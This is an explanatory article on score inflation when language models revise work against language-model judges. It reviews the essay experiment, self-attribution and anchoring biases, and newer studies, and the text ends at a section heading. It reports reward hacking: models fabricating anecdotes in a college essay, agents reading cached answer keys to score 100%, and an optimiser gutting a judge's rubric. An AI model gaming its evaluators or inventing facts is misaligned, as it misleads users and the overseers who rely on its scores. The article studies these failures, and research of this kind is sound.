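# Score inflation when language models revise their work against language-model judges

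## How a revision loop works and how score inflation is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to an instruction, called a prompt. Many people now use one in a revision loop, in which the model writes a draft, a language-model judge comments on the draft and scores it, the model rewrites it, and the judge scores the new version. Score inflation is a rise in the judge's scores over these revisions without a matching rise in any independent measure of quality. Human readers may see no improvement, or may find the last version worse than the first. Researchers have looked for score inflation in college essays, research papers, translations and tables transcribed from images, with mixed results.

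### From draft to score and back

Suppose a tenant wants a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The model that writes and rewrites the letter is the generator. The judge assesses each draft against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In this case, the letter should describe the fault, set a date for the repair and stay polite. The judge returns a score, say 6 out of 10, and comments, such as that the letter gives no date. The generator receives the draft, the comments and usually the score, and writes a new letter with a date in it. One pass of judging and rewriting is a round. The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds or until the judge returns no more criticisms. The generator and judge can be two different models, but very often they are the same model with two different prompts, which researchers call self-refinement.

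Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave self-refinement its standard form. Their algorithm needs one model $M$ and three prompts, for drafting, criticising and rewriting. Write $x$ for the task, $y_t$ for the version after $t$ rounds and $f_t$ for the comments on that version. The next version is then

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

so the generator sees every earlier draft along with every earlier comment. The criticism step has a narrower view, since there $M$ gets only the task and the current draft. The prompts ask for comments that point to a particular phrase and propose a particular change. This matters a good deal. When the researchers substituted generic comments in a task where the model had to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT's result fell from 43.2 to 31.2.

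Madaan and colleagues found an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single answer from the same model, across seven tasks and at most four rounds of revision. With GPT-4 as the model, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Mathematics scores barely changed (92.9 to 93.1 for GPT-4) because the model could not tell when an answer was wrong. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain in mathematics passed 5% when the model had an outside source to identify incorrect answers. The researchers also examined 35 failures in code and mathematics and traced nearly all of them to bad feedback. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%. Some of the evidence is partly circular, because for several tasks the researchers used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human preference, alongside blind human comparisons on a subset.

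Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the case for trusting a language model as a judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected answers from six chat models to 80 open-ended questions and had both GPT-4 and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, pick the better of two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with the humans was near 100% when one model was far better than the other, but about 70% when the two were close. Agreement in a revision loop is probably nearer the lower figure, since successive drafts of the same letter differ very little.

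Zheng and colleagues also found flaws in LLM judges that could inflate scores in a revision loop. They took 23 answers containing a list and padded each list with rephrased copies of its own items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. These percentages are for 2023 models, but a few rounds of "add more detail" would produce this kind of padding.

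People accept these risks because human review is slow and expensive. AI companies now offer the loop as a product feature. In Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define outcomes*, the user supplies a rubric, a grader checks the work against it, and the agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) revises for 3 rounds by default and 20 at most. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) advertises the feature as a way to get good work without a person reviewing each attempt, and reports gains of up to 10 points in task success on the company's own tests.

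In a 2026 post on long-running agents, an engineer at Anthropic reports messier results from the same practice, using 5 to 15 rounds of revision on web page designs. Agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. A separate judge was still too generous, though it was easier to tune towards scepticism than the generator. Scores generally rose over the rounds, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. This preference is one person's taste, unsupported by ratings, but the experiments on score inflation try to measure the same mismatch between scores and preference.

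### A definition that subtracts the starting point

Let $J_t$ be the judge's average score after $t$ rounds and $H_t$ the independent score of the same texts, for instance the average rating by human readers. Both must use one scale. Score inflation after $t$ rounds is

$$I_t = (J_t - J_0) - (H_t - H_0)$$

or, with the terms in another order, the gap between judge and readers now minus the gap at the start. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proposes the same subtraction for a wider class of systems, in order to separate an error that the judge had from the beginning from an error that optimisation has enlarged. Some invented numbers show what the subtraction does.

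| Case (all numbers invented) | Judge, start to end | Readers, start to end | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 6.0 to 7.5 | 6.0 to 7.5 | 0 |
| Judge always 1.5 points too kind | 7.5 to 8.5 | 6.0 to 7.0 | 0 |
| Quality flat, judge's score up | 6.0 to 8.0 | 6.0 to 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality down, judge's score up | 6.0 to 8.5 | 6.0 to 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Judge doubles every real gain | 6.0 to 8.0 | 6.0 to 7.0 | 1.0 |

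A judge that always scores 1.5 points too high misleads anyone who reads its score as a grade, but it does no harm inside the loop. Wahi points out that adding the same constant to every true score keeps the texts in the right order, so choosing the highest-scoring texts cannot make the work systematically worse. A high score alone therefore does not show whether scores have inflated, and an experiment cannot measure inflation without a score for the first draft.

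The last row of the table shows a limit of the formula. Subtraction removes a constant error but does not correct for a stretched scale. A judge that scores every real gain of one point as two still ranks all the texts perfectly, but the formula gives an inflation of 1.0 for a one-point gain. Two sets of marks from 1 to 10 are not necessarily on the same scale. Wahi advises reporting the judge's score and the independent score as well as their difference. The difference is most informative when the two scores move in opposite directions, because stretching a scale cannot turn a fall into a rise.

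The remaining alternative explanation is chance. A judge that scores the same letter twice may give it a 6 and then a 7, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. This noise raises some scores and lowers others, so averaging over many texts cancels most of it. But within a run, every later round's inflation is calculated from the same starting score, so one unluckily low $J_0$ makes the entire run look inflated. The usual safeguard is to calculate the inflation for each text and compare the average with its standard error. With 25 texts whose individual values have a standard deviation of 1.5 (also an invented figure), the standard error is $1.5/\sqrt{25} = 0.3$. Noise could then easily explain an average inflation of 0.3, but not one of 2.7. If the loop keeps only the best-scored version, however, noise pushes the kept scores upward, because the loop favors versions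 that scored high by luck.

Small test sets make this worse. A second paper by Wahi, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), describes months of running automatic improvement loops on contract review and code assessment. Rerunning an unchanged test suite typically moved the result by at most one case, but the suites held between 9 and 100 cases, and one case in a suite of 9 is 11 percentage points.

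### Separating what the judge sees from what the text contains

A judge can overrate a late draft for two reasons. Revision may have changed the text in ways that raise the judge's score but that readers do not like. Other material in the judge's prompt may also affect the score. In many loops, the prompt includes the earlier drafts, the judge's earlier comments and signs that the generator has followed them.

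To tell these apart, Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, scored every draft twice in their experiment on college essays revised by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The in-loop judge, which they call "online", gives the feedback that drives the revisions and may see earlier rounds. The fresh judge, which they call "offline", is the same model with the same rubric, but it sees only the current text and has no influence on later drafts. Its position is therefore that of a human rater who receives a single essay. With these two scores and a human score $H$, the gap splits into two parts:

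$$J_{\text{in-loop}} - H = (J_{\text{in-loop}} - J_{\text{fresh}}) + (J_{\text{fresh}} - H)$$

The equation holds for any numbers because the fresh judge's score cancels. It is useful because each bracket has a meaning. The in-loop judge and the fresh judge are the same model reading the same text, so apart from noise, only the surrounding context can make their scores differ. We call this difference the context part. The fresh judge and the human rater are shown the same material, so the difference between their scores comes from the text and from how the model reads it. We call this difference the text part.

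In an invented example, the in-loop judge, a fresh judge and human readers all give the first draft a 6. After several rounds of revision, the in-loop judge gives 8.5, the fresh judge 6.5 and the readers 5.8. The gap between the in-loop judge and the readers is 2.7 points, of which 2.0 come from context and 0.7 from the text. The whole gap is inflation because all three scores were equal at the start. If they were not, the calculation must subtract each part's starting value. Otherwise, the text part will include a judge's constant leniency as if revision had caused it.

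The two parts need different remedies. Reporting the fresh judge's score instead of the in-loop score removes the 2.0 points without changing the letter. The other 0.7 remains because the fresh judge rates the revised letter half a point higher than the original, while readers rate it slightly lower. Some of that gap may come from self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output higher than independent assessment supports.

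However, the split only sorts the final scores and does not trace their causes all the way back. A judge swayed by its context may write different comments, which then shape the next draft, and that influence is included in the text part.

Commercial versions of the loop differ on this point. Anthropic's grader works in a separate context window so that the agent's choices do not influence it. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes in its documentation a grader that reviews the transcript of the agent's work. LangChain's design leaves more room for a context part, although a transcript can also hold evidence that a grader needs, such as whether the agent ran the tests.

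### Reward hacking without training

Score inflation in a revision loop is a case of an older problem, reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which a system optimises an imperfect proxy for what its designers want and ends up performing poorly by the true standard. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value. If the system can behave in any way at all, the only unhackable proxies are those that are constant and those that rank everything exactly as the true standard does. Practically every judge is therefore hackable in principle, but whether hacking occurs in a particular loop has to be tested by experiment.

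*Correlated Proxies* (2024) says reward hacking occurs when the optimised system does worse, by the true standard, than the system it started from. In a revision loop, this means that readers prefer the first draft to the last. In the invented example they do, rating the first draft 6 and the last 5.8. If they had rated the last draft 6.4, there would still be 2.1 points of inflation, but no reward hacking by this definition, because the letter would have improved.

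Researchers first studied reward hacking in training, which sets a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A revision loop leaves the weights unchanged, so anything that accumulates over the rounds is in the context window, the text the model can see as it writes. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* uses the term in-context reward hacking for cases where the judge's scores for the generator keep rising while quality, as rated by humans on the same rubric, stagnates or falls.

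The term "in-context reward hacking" has a second meaning in the literature. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, use it for a model that causes harmful side effects while pursuing a goal during use. In their example, an agent that must raise engagement on Twitter rereads its earlier tweets and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. That agent achieves its stated goal, whereas in score inflation the model fails to achieve its stated goal of producing a better text.

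Scores can inflate even when the model does not intend to fool its judge. If the judge overrates formal phrasing, its comments will ask for formal phrasing, the generator will follow those instructions, and the score will rise. Wahi argues more generally that preferring high-scoring outputs is enough to push a system towards outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly, even if nothing in the system represents the judge's mistakes. In one of Wahi's production loops, an automatic optimiser rewrote the prompt of a model that had to find defects and explain them. The judge's pass rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt used the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

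### What can serve as the independent measure

Any measurement of inflation is only as good as $H$, the score from outside the loop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals used to steer self-improving systems, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of itself at the bottom. They observe that the strongest demonstrated improvements used signals near the top of that ranking. Experiments on revision loops mostly use three kinds of measure for $H$, and each can go wrong in a different way.

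**Human ratings** are a natural choice for letters and essays, whose quality depends largely on what readers think. They take time and money, and readers disagree. Zheng's labellers agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded, but only 63% when ties were included. Raters can also be swayed. When Zheng and colleagues showed labellers GPT-4's reasoning in cases where the two had disagreed, the labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. A rater who has read the judge's comments is therefore no longer independent of the judge. Seeing earlier drafts could also bias a rater, so the researchers in the essay experiment never gave one annotator two drafts from the same run of the loop.

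**Reference-based metrics** compare a text with a known good answer, often by counting shared words. They take little compute and give repeatable results. Zheng and colleagues consider them ineffective for open-ended questions, which have many good answers with few words in common. Wahi found a similar problem in a much narrower task, where a model had to copy out the relevant span of a contract. An answer passed if at least half of the combined words in the answer and the reference appeared in both, and correct answers failed because they left out boilerplate. In a revision loop, a rewrite that keeps the meaning but changes the wording loses overlap and lowers $H$, which registers as inflation even though there may be none. The reference can also be wrong. A corrupted label in one of Wahi's data sets led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules to match it.

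**Exact checks** test something with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the final number matches the key or whether the program passes its tests, so they leave little room for taste or noise. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses a hidden check of this kind to expose wrong answers that a judge had accepted. Exact checks can still miss errors, because faulty reasoning can produce the right number and a test suite covers only part of what a program must do. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* concerns agents that improve an easy-to-run execution metric while their performance under more realistic evaluation stays flat or declines. Exact checks also stop working once the system can access the answers. Some of the agents in Wahi's loops read cached answer keys and scored 100%, when their true capability was 68%.

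Any of the three stops being independent once the loop selects on it. In an early prototype, Wahi had an optimiser rewrite the instructions of a judge of code quality and keep whichever version came closest to reference scores on a five-point scale. One candidate replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a default of 3 everywhere, which was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser selected the version with the placeholder.

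## College essays revised by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In the essay experiment of July 2024, Pan and colleagues had human readers score the text from every round on the same rubric that the judge used. They reported that no earlier work had shown a judge's scores diverging from human readers' scores on a shared rubric. Wenda Xu and colleagues, who found inflated scores in other tasks at about the same time, relied mostly on reference-based metrics. With GPT-3.5 as both generator and judge, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to current systems. The design is still useful because it includes a comparison that tests the researchers' explanation of the gap, and the results of that comparison weaken the explanation.

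### The essays, the loop and the readers

The essays come from a public collection of personal statements for college applications. The collection dates from 2019, so presumably no language model helped the students. Pan and colleagues used 23 essays, after removing passages about particular colleges and anything that could identify a writer. They chose this task because the scoring is subjective, an essay can always be improved, and the task resembles the use of AI in school admissions.

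Their rubric has four items: Conventions (grammar and punctuation), Depth (how the writer connects an experience to an idea), Details (vivid description) and Style (the writer's voice). Each item gets 1 to 10 points, and the essay also gets an overall score. The rubric describes each band of scores. For Depth, a 4 to 6 means the reflection only restates a belief in general terms, while a 9 or 10 means it emerges from the event itself and leaves the reader with ideas to think about. To calibrate the models, the researchers added two sample essays with scores, one from a well-known writing guide and one of poorer quality.

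The judge's prompt includes the sentence "I will improve my essay according to your feedback" and a request for suggestions even when the essay is good. The generator's prompt includes an instruction to edit the essay, not just copy it. Neither prompt mentions that the other party is a language model.

Each run lasted five rounds and yielded six texts, counting the student's original. The same model always served as both generator and judge, at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in its choice of words. Pan and colleagues varied how much of the conversation each role was given, either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations. With 23 essays in each combination, there were 92 runs for GPT-3.5 and 92 for GPT-4.

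For the independent measure, the researchers hired 23 readers through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, at $25 an hour. All were native English speakers with a background in the humanities and completed a trial round on essays of known quality. Three readers scored each essay, in shuffled order, and no reader scored two essays from the same run.

That last rule is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The 184 runs produced 920 revised essays and therefore 2,760 ratings, or 120 per reader if the readers shared the work equally. Those 120 essays were revisions of only 23 originals, so a typical reader must have read about five versions of each student's essay, all from different runs. Because of the shuffling, this familiarity should not have favoured early rounds over late ones, but it may well have made the ratings noisier. Pan and colleagues do not report how often the three readers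 of an essay agreed.

### How the scores moved

GPT-3.5, as the in-loop judge, and the human readers gave similar scores to the students' original essays. The large gap between their scores after several rounds of revision is therefore inflation, not constant leniency. The fresh judge, which was given only one essay at a time, stayed close to the human readers' scores. Pan and colleagues publish these averages as curves, without a table, so the results are a better guide to the direction of the changes than to their size in points.

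On most rubric items, the readers saw some improvement at first, which then stopped after one round or reversed in the last few. The drop in their scores at the end therefore doesn't show that they preferred the student's original to the final version. The loop clearly meets the researchers' own definition of in-context reward hacking, which requires only that quality stagnate while the judge's scores rise. Whether it also meets the stricter definition, which requires the last text to be worse than the first, depends on how far the readers' scores fell from their peak. In either case, the later rounds with GPT-3.5 added little that readers valued.

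The four combinations of history gave an unexpected pattern.

| Earlier rounds the generator sees | Earlier rounds the judge sees | Gap between in-loop judge and readers (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

If a longer history were enough to mislead the judge, the two unequal combinations should have produced at least as large a gap as the 1-and-1 combination, since one role receives more history and the other receives the same amount. Pan and colleagues conclude that the gap depends most on whether the two roles receive the same history, and that a longer shared history widens it.

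The readers and the GPT-3.5 judge agreed strongly on only one rubric item, Conventions, where both sets of scores kept rising. This item is the closest to an exact check because it covers errors such as missing commas, which GPT-3.5 was good at fixing. For Depth, Details and Style, the judge's scores kept rising but the readers' did not. If a revision loop reported only an overall score, a user would see steady progress without knowing that it was partly better punctuation and partly inflation.

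GPT-4 did better. The readers' scores lagged behind the in-loop scores in the middle rounds but rose later, so the two never moved in opposite directions as they had with GPT-3.5. The loop seems to have produced both real improvement and some inflation. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible to inflation, but they leave the question to future work, and two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

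### One essay through five rounds

Pan and colleagues print one complete run for each model. The GPT-3.5 run starts from an essay in which a student forms a choral speaking team, finds that 29 members have skipped a practice, and wins them over by having lunch with them. The writer and the judge both see three earlier rounds. The table below shows the judge's scores, with a plain average of the five items added in the last column.

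| Text | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.8 |
| After round 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7.6 |
| After round 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.6 |
| After round 3 (text unchanged) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8.0 |
| After round 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.6 |
| After round 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8.0 |

(Originality does not appear in the published four-item rubric, so the printed runs may come from a slightly different version of the prompts.)

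The first rewrite gains three points for Details. The judge criticized the original for lacking vivid sensory description and praised the rewrite for having it. Yet the rewrite has the same rain, mud and headache. Where the student wrote "Muddy water clung to my pants", GPT-3.5 wrote "Each step splashed muddy water onto my pants". It also replaced an image, the shadow that the student felt closing in, with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment". The smoother prose may deserve a higher mark for Style, but it is hard to find enough new detail to justify three more points for Details.

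In the second round, GPT-3.5 changed only the beginning and the end, leaving the five middle paragraphs identical. The wind now howls "relentlessly" instead of "loudly", the rain is "torrential" instead of "heavy", and the missing members are "absent". The ending has two new sentences about building trust and inspiring others, and the Depth score rises from 7 to 9. Those sentences repeat the essay's moral in more general language, which sounds closer to the rubric's description of a 4 to 6. They do, however, address the judge's previous comment, which included a request for "deeper reflection on the broader implications of the author's experience". The same phrase appears as praise in the next comment.

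That comment also contains no suggestions, although the prompt requires them. The generator had nothing to act on and returned the same essay, despite the instruction not to copy. The two printed texts are identical in all seven paragraphs. The judge then lowered the unchanged essay's score from 9 to 8 for Depth and from 9 to 7 for Details. Its new comment begins with the same praise as before, word for word, followed by a request for more detail about how the student inspired the team.

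The drop could have occurred because the model chooses its words partly at random or because the history in its prompt had grown by a round, and one pair of scores is not enough to tell which. The unchanged essay lost as many points for Details as the new ending had gained for Depth, so a single run proves little and the argument must rest on an average over many essays.

In the original essay, the student promises the team a place in the district's top three and ends with an offhand joke revealing that they got it. In the fourth round, GPT-3.5 replaced the joke with two sentences about an empathetic and inclusive approach to leadership. A human reader would probably mind, because the essay no longer reports the outcome. The new sentences contain none of the specifics that the judge had just asked for, but the Details score rose by a point. In the fifth round, GPT-3.5 added one more similar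 sentence, and every score returned to its round 3 level.

There are no published human scores for this run alone, so nobody can calculate its score inflation. After the first round, GPT-3.5 mostly inserted text into the choral speaking essay, and related evidence suggests that readers dislike such additions. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), an experiment in which Gemini, Claude and GPT models repeatedly revised documents, larger insertions were associated with lower user ratings and larger deletions with higher ones. The amount of inserted text had no significant effect on correctness.

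A different problem in the GPT-4 run is that the model invented personal anecdotes. The student's text was a short, impersonal essay on happiness, and personal anecdotes were requested in the judge's comments. GPT-4 added a lonely semester at college, during which the narrator finds comfort in a line from Seneca, and a best friend called Lisa, a lawyer who has learned to "dance in the rain". In its comments, the judge credited the college anecdote and the Seneca quotation with making the essay more relatable, and the story about Lisa with giving a real-world example of its main argument. After three rounds the essay scored 10 out of 10 on every item.

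In a real application, this would be a false account of the applicant's life. But the rubric does not cover truthfulness, and a reader who sees only one version cannot know that Lisa does not exist. Human ratings could therefore rise along with the judge's while the essay became useless to the student who wrote it. The better agreement between GPT-4 and the readers does not rule this out, because both used the same incomplete rubric.

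### Why a shared model cannot be the whole explanation

Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to using one model as both generator and judge. A model may rely on shortcuts when it assesses an essay, such as treating a closing paragraph about personal growth as a sign of depth. If the generator and the judge run on the same weights, they share these shortcuts, so the generator writes what the judge overrates. Over the rounds, the essay drifts towards what the researchers call a shared adversarial example, a text that both wrongly rate as good.

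Under this account, the late essays exploited weaknesses in the shared weights, so the fresh judge, which also runs on those weights, should overrate them too. With GPT-3.5, however, the fresh judge's scores stayed near the readers' while the in-loop scores rose above both. Shared weights alone therefore cannot explain why the two judges differed. In the split introduced earlier, the text part $J_{\text{fresh}} - H$ was small, and nearly all of the gap was in the context part $J_{\text{in-loop}} - J_{\text{fresh}}$.

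Using the same model as generator and judge could still contribute to the inflation. Perhaps the conversation history misleads only a judge that shares the generator's model, because that model's reasoning and phrasing have an especially strong effect on the judge's scores. Pan and colleagues did not test this by having a different model judge the essays with the same history. The fresh judge may also have overrated the late essays slightly, by an amount too small to notice with 23 essays.

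Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers propose a version of this explanation in which the context is the cause. As the conversation grows, the opening instructions that distinguish the judge from the generator make up a smaller part of the prompt, so both roles may come to misread the rubric in the same way. This fits the behaviour of the fresh judge, which has no earlier conversation in its context, and the finding that a longer shared history widens the gap.

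It is less clear how the conversation would raise the score. The judge may score a revision higher simply because it expects revisions to be better. *MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system of language models that write and review market research reports, considers this explanation for its own rising scores. To test it, the researchers had a language model compare an earlier and a later version of each of 20 reports without telling it which round each came from. The model still consistently preferred the later version, so expectation was not the only cause there. In the equivalent check on the essays, the fresh GPT-3.5 judge did not rate the revisions as highly as the in-loop judge had, so expectation remains a possible explanation for the essay scores.

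A second candidate is the earlier score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how such a score affects a judge when the text stays the same. They had eight models score 20 texts with and without a note that presented the text as a revision and gave a previous score. The previous score was a random number below 4 on a scale of 0 to 5, unrelated to the text. The note lowered the average score for seven of the eight models, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

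Anchoring of this kind would work against inflation in the essay loop. At least in the early rounds, the scores in the judge's history are usually lower than the one it is about to give, so they should hold the in-loop scores down. If GPT-3.5 has the same tendency, something else in its history must have outweighed it. The essay judge's history included written comments and earlier drafts, while the notes used by Kapetanovic and colleagues contained neither.

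The choral speaking essay suggests how comments could have this effect. The in-loop judge's context includes its earlier comment calling for deeper reflection, and the next version of the essay ends with two new sentences of reflection. The judge's score may partly reflect whether the generator followed that advice. A fresh judge, like a human reader, has only the essay, and the two added sentences are rather flat. This is a conjecture from one printed run, though the repeated phrase about "broader implications" is consistent with it. Another possible cause, which the design does not isolate, is self-attribution bias, where a judge rates work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own earlier turn.

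### The weak point: unequal histories

None of these explanations easily accounts for the results when the generator and judge see different amounts of history. In one set of runs, both see one round. In another, the generator sees three rounds and the judge sees one. The judge sees the same amount of history in both sets, so if the gap appears only in the first, the cause must lie in what the generator wrote. But the fresh judge, reading the same essays, did not overrate them in either set. The essays would therefore have to mislead a judge only when it also sees the preceding round, and only when the generator saw no more than that round. Credit for following advice could explain the first condition but not obviously the second, because a generator that sees three rounds also sees the latest advice.

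A more mundane explanation is that the gap did not vanish. Pan and colleagues report that the difference between the in-loop judge and the readers was statistically insignificant when the histories were unequal, meaning the data could not distinguish it from zero. With only 23 essays per combination, a test can easily miss a moderate gap. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the invented figure used earlier, the standard error for 23 essays is about 0.31. An average gap of 0.7 points would then be 2.2 standard errors from zero, above the usual significance threshold of about 2, while a gap of 0.5 would be 1.6 standard errors from zero and fall below it. Yet the 0.2-point difference between those gaps is well within the noise. Showing that equal histories matter requires comparing the gaps with each other, and the paper reports no such test.

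The evidence for the context effect is stronger than the evidence that equal histories play a role in it. Two judges with the same weights scored the same essays differently, in a direction that human readers contradicted. The evidence on equal histories is a null result. Designers of revision loops therefore have good reason to score the final text with a fresh judge, but little reason to expect that showing the generator and the judge different amounts of history would solve the problem.

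### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. Two experiments from 2026 come fairly close. In both, the judge sees only the current version, so they offer some evidence about inflation in the text but none about the context effect that dominated with GPT-3.5.

In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol draft patent applications for nine inventions and revise them using a separate judge's reports. At the model's fastest setting, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 by the fourth round. Drafts revised without the judge's report reached 6.33, so most of the gain came from revision alone, and the judge's advice added the other 0.38 points on the same judge's scale.

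A patent attorney also scored 22 of the drafts. The judge scored them 1.85 points higher overall, but this comparison pools drafts from different conditions, so the gap could reflect a constant leniency that existed before any revision. The judge and the attorney ranked the drafts similarly on the quality of the figures, with a correlation of 0.83 (where 1 is perfect agreement). On the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects, the correlation was only 0.10, even though the average scores nearly matched. As with grammar in the essays, agreement was good on a part of the work that is comparatively easy to check. Revising drafts to raise the judge's claims score would mean optimizing for a number almost unrelated to the attorney's assessment.

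*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tests the condition that Pan and colleagues left out, in which one model judges another's work. Seven models each wrote data science projects and graded projects by all seven. Each project consisted of scripts to download and analyse a dataset, along with a short paper on the results. Over two rounds of feedback, the average score rose from 59% to 76%. On average, models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other six models did, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were stricter with their own work than the other graders were.

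Scores here also varied when the text did not change, as with the choral speaking essay that lost points. When the same model graded the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. About half of the score changes from one round to the next were smaller than the grader's noise. The papers also kept getting longer, from a median of about 3,600 words to 4,300.

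Alexander also ran every project to see whether its scripts worked and its paper could be produced. The writer and the grader both receive the result, so this exact check is not independent of the loop, but it can be compared with the scores. After two rounds of feedback, 79% of projects ran, against 80% after two rounds of revision without feedback. Scores from graders other than the writer were 73% with feedback and 65% without. A project can improve in ways that don't affect whether it runs. Still, Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 17 working projects out of 21 to 12 over the rounds of feedback, while its average score rose by 11 points. Its marks for reproducibility fell only from 65% to 63%, and its marks for referencing rose from 55% to 71%.

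## The same work rated in its own conversation and in a fresh one

The essay experiment could not show whether the in-loop judge's scores rose because of the earlier drafts, its own comments or its own earlier scores. Other researchers have kept a piece of work fixed and changed one part of the judge's context at a time. Most of their experiments stop at a single rating, so they can show which parts of a conversation influence a rating but not how much that influence grows over several rounds.

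### One code patch in three positions

A chat transcript is a series of turns, each labeled as the user's or the assistant's, and the assistant is the model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's rating of a piece of work depends on whose turn the work is in. In their baseline, the work is in a user turn in a new conversation. In the previous-turn version, the work is in an assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model writes the work and rates it within one reply. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the same work as more correct or less risky when the work is in its own turn than in the baseline.

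The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025. They also varied who had produced the work, since anyone with access to the transcript can paste text from another source into an assistant turn.

Their clearest results come from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that check each fix. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong answers would be common. The model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. The tests then provided an exact check of whether the patch worked, without influencing the rating.

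Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random ratings give 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation (the baseline), 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 0.89 when the patch and rating were in the same reply. GPT-5 therefore put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in the baseline and about 11 in 100 in the same reply.

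The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding a constant to every rating would not change it. The drop therefore means that some incorrect patches were now rated above correct ones they had previously ranked below. Ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, perhaps partly because a correct patch already rated 9 has little room to rise.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same positions, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so placing a patch in an assistant turn had little effect when the rater had not written it. Across pairs of models, the bias in code ratings was also strongest when a model rated its own work, and Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own output in some way. Their results for essays by other writers are less clear. They describe a shift towards leniency, but under the accompanying table's stated sign convention,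 seven of the ten models became harsher.

Larger budgets for hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias when Claude Sonnet 4 rated the security risk of patches. Stating the author also made little difference when the patch was in a user turn. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named that model, another model or nobody as the author.

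### From a lenient rating to a rising score

Lenient rating causes score inflation only when it favors later drafts over earlier ones. If a model writes the first draft and every revision, a constant bonus for work in its own turn raises every score equally and cancels out of the change between drafts. If a person wrote the first draft, as in the essay experiment, only the rewrites get the bonus. The judge's score then jumps at the first rewrite and stays too high, but the bias doesn't raise it further with later rewrites.

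A bias that grows as the work gets worse can cause more inflation. In an invented example, suppose the judge overrates a working patch by half a point and a broken one by two points. If a revision breaks a working patch, lowering its true quality from 9 to 4, the judge's score falls only from 9.5 to 6. By the earlier formula, that is an inflation of 1.5 points. This kind of bias can hide damage, but it cannot explain a score that rises while quality stays the same.

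The layout of the conversation also matters because it determines whether the drafts appear in the judge's own turns. If drafting and judging share a conversation, the drafts are in assistant turns, as in the previous-turn test. If the judge has a separate conversation, the drafts usually arrive as user text, and the judge's own turns contain its comments and scores. Those earlier scores could then affect the new one, or the judge could reward a draft for following its advice. Researchers have tested own-turn bias and the influence of earlier scores with the work held fixed, but nobody appears to have directly tested whether judges reward drafts for following their advice.

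### How far a model stands by its own turn

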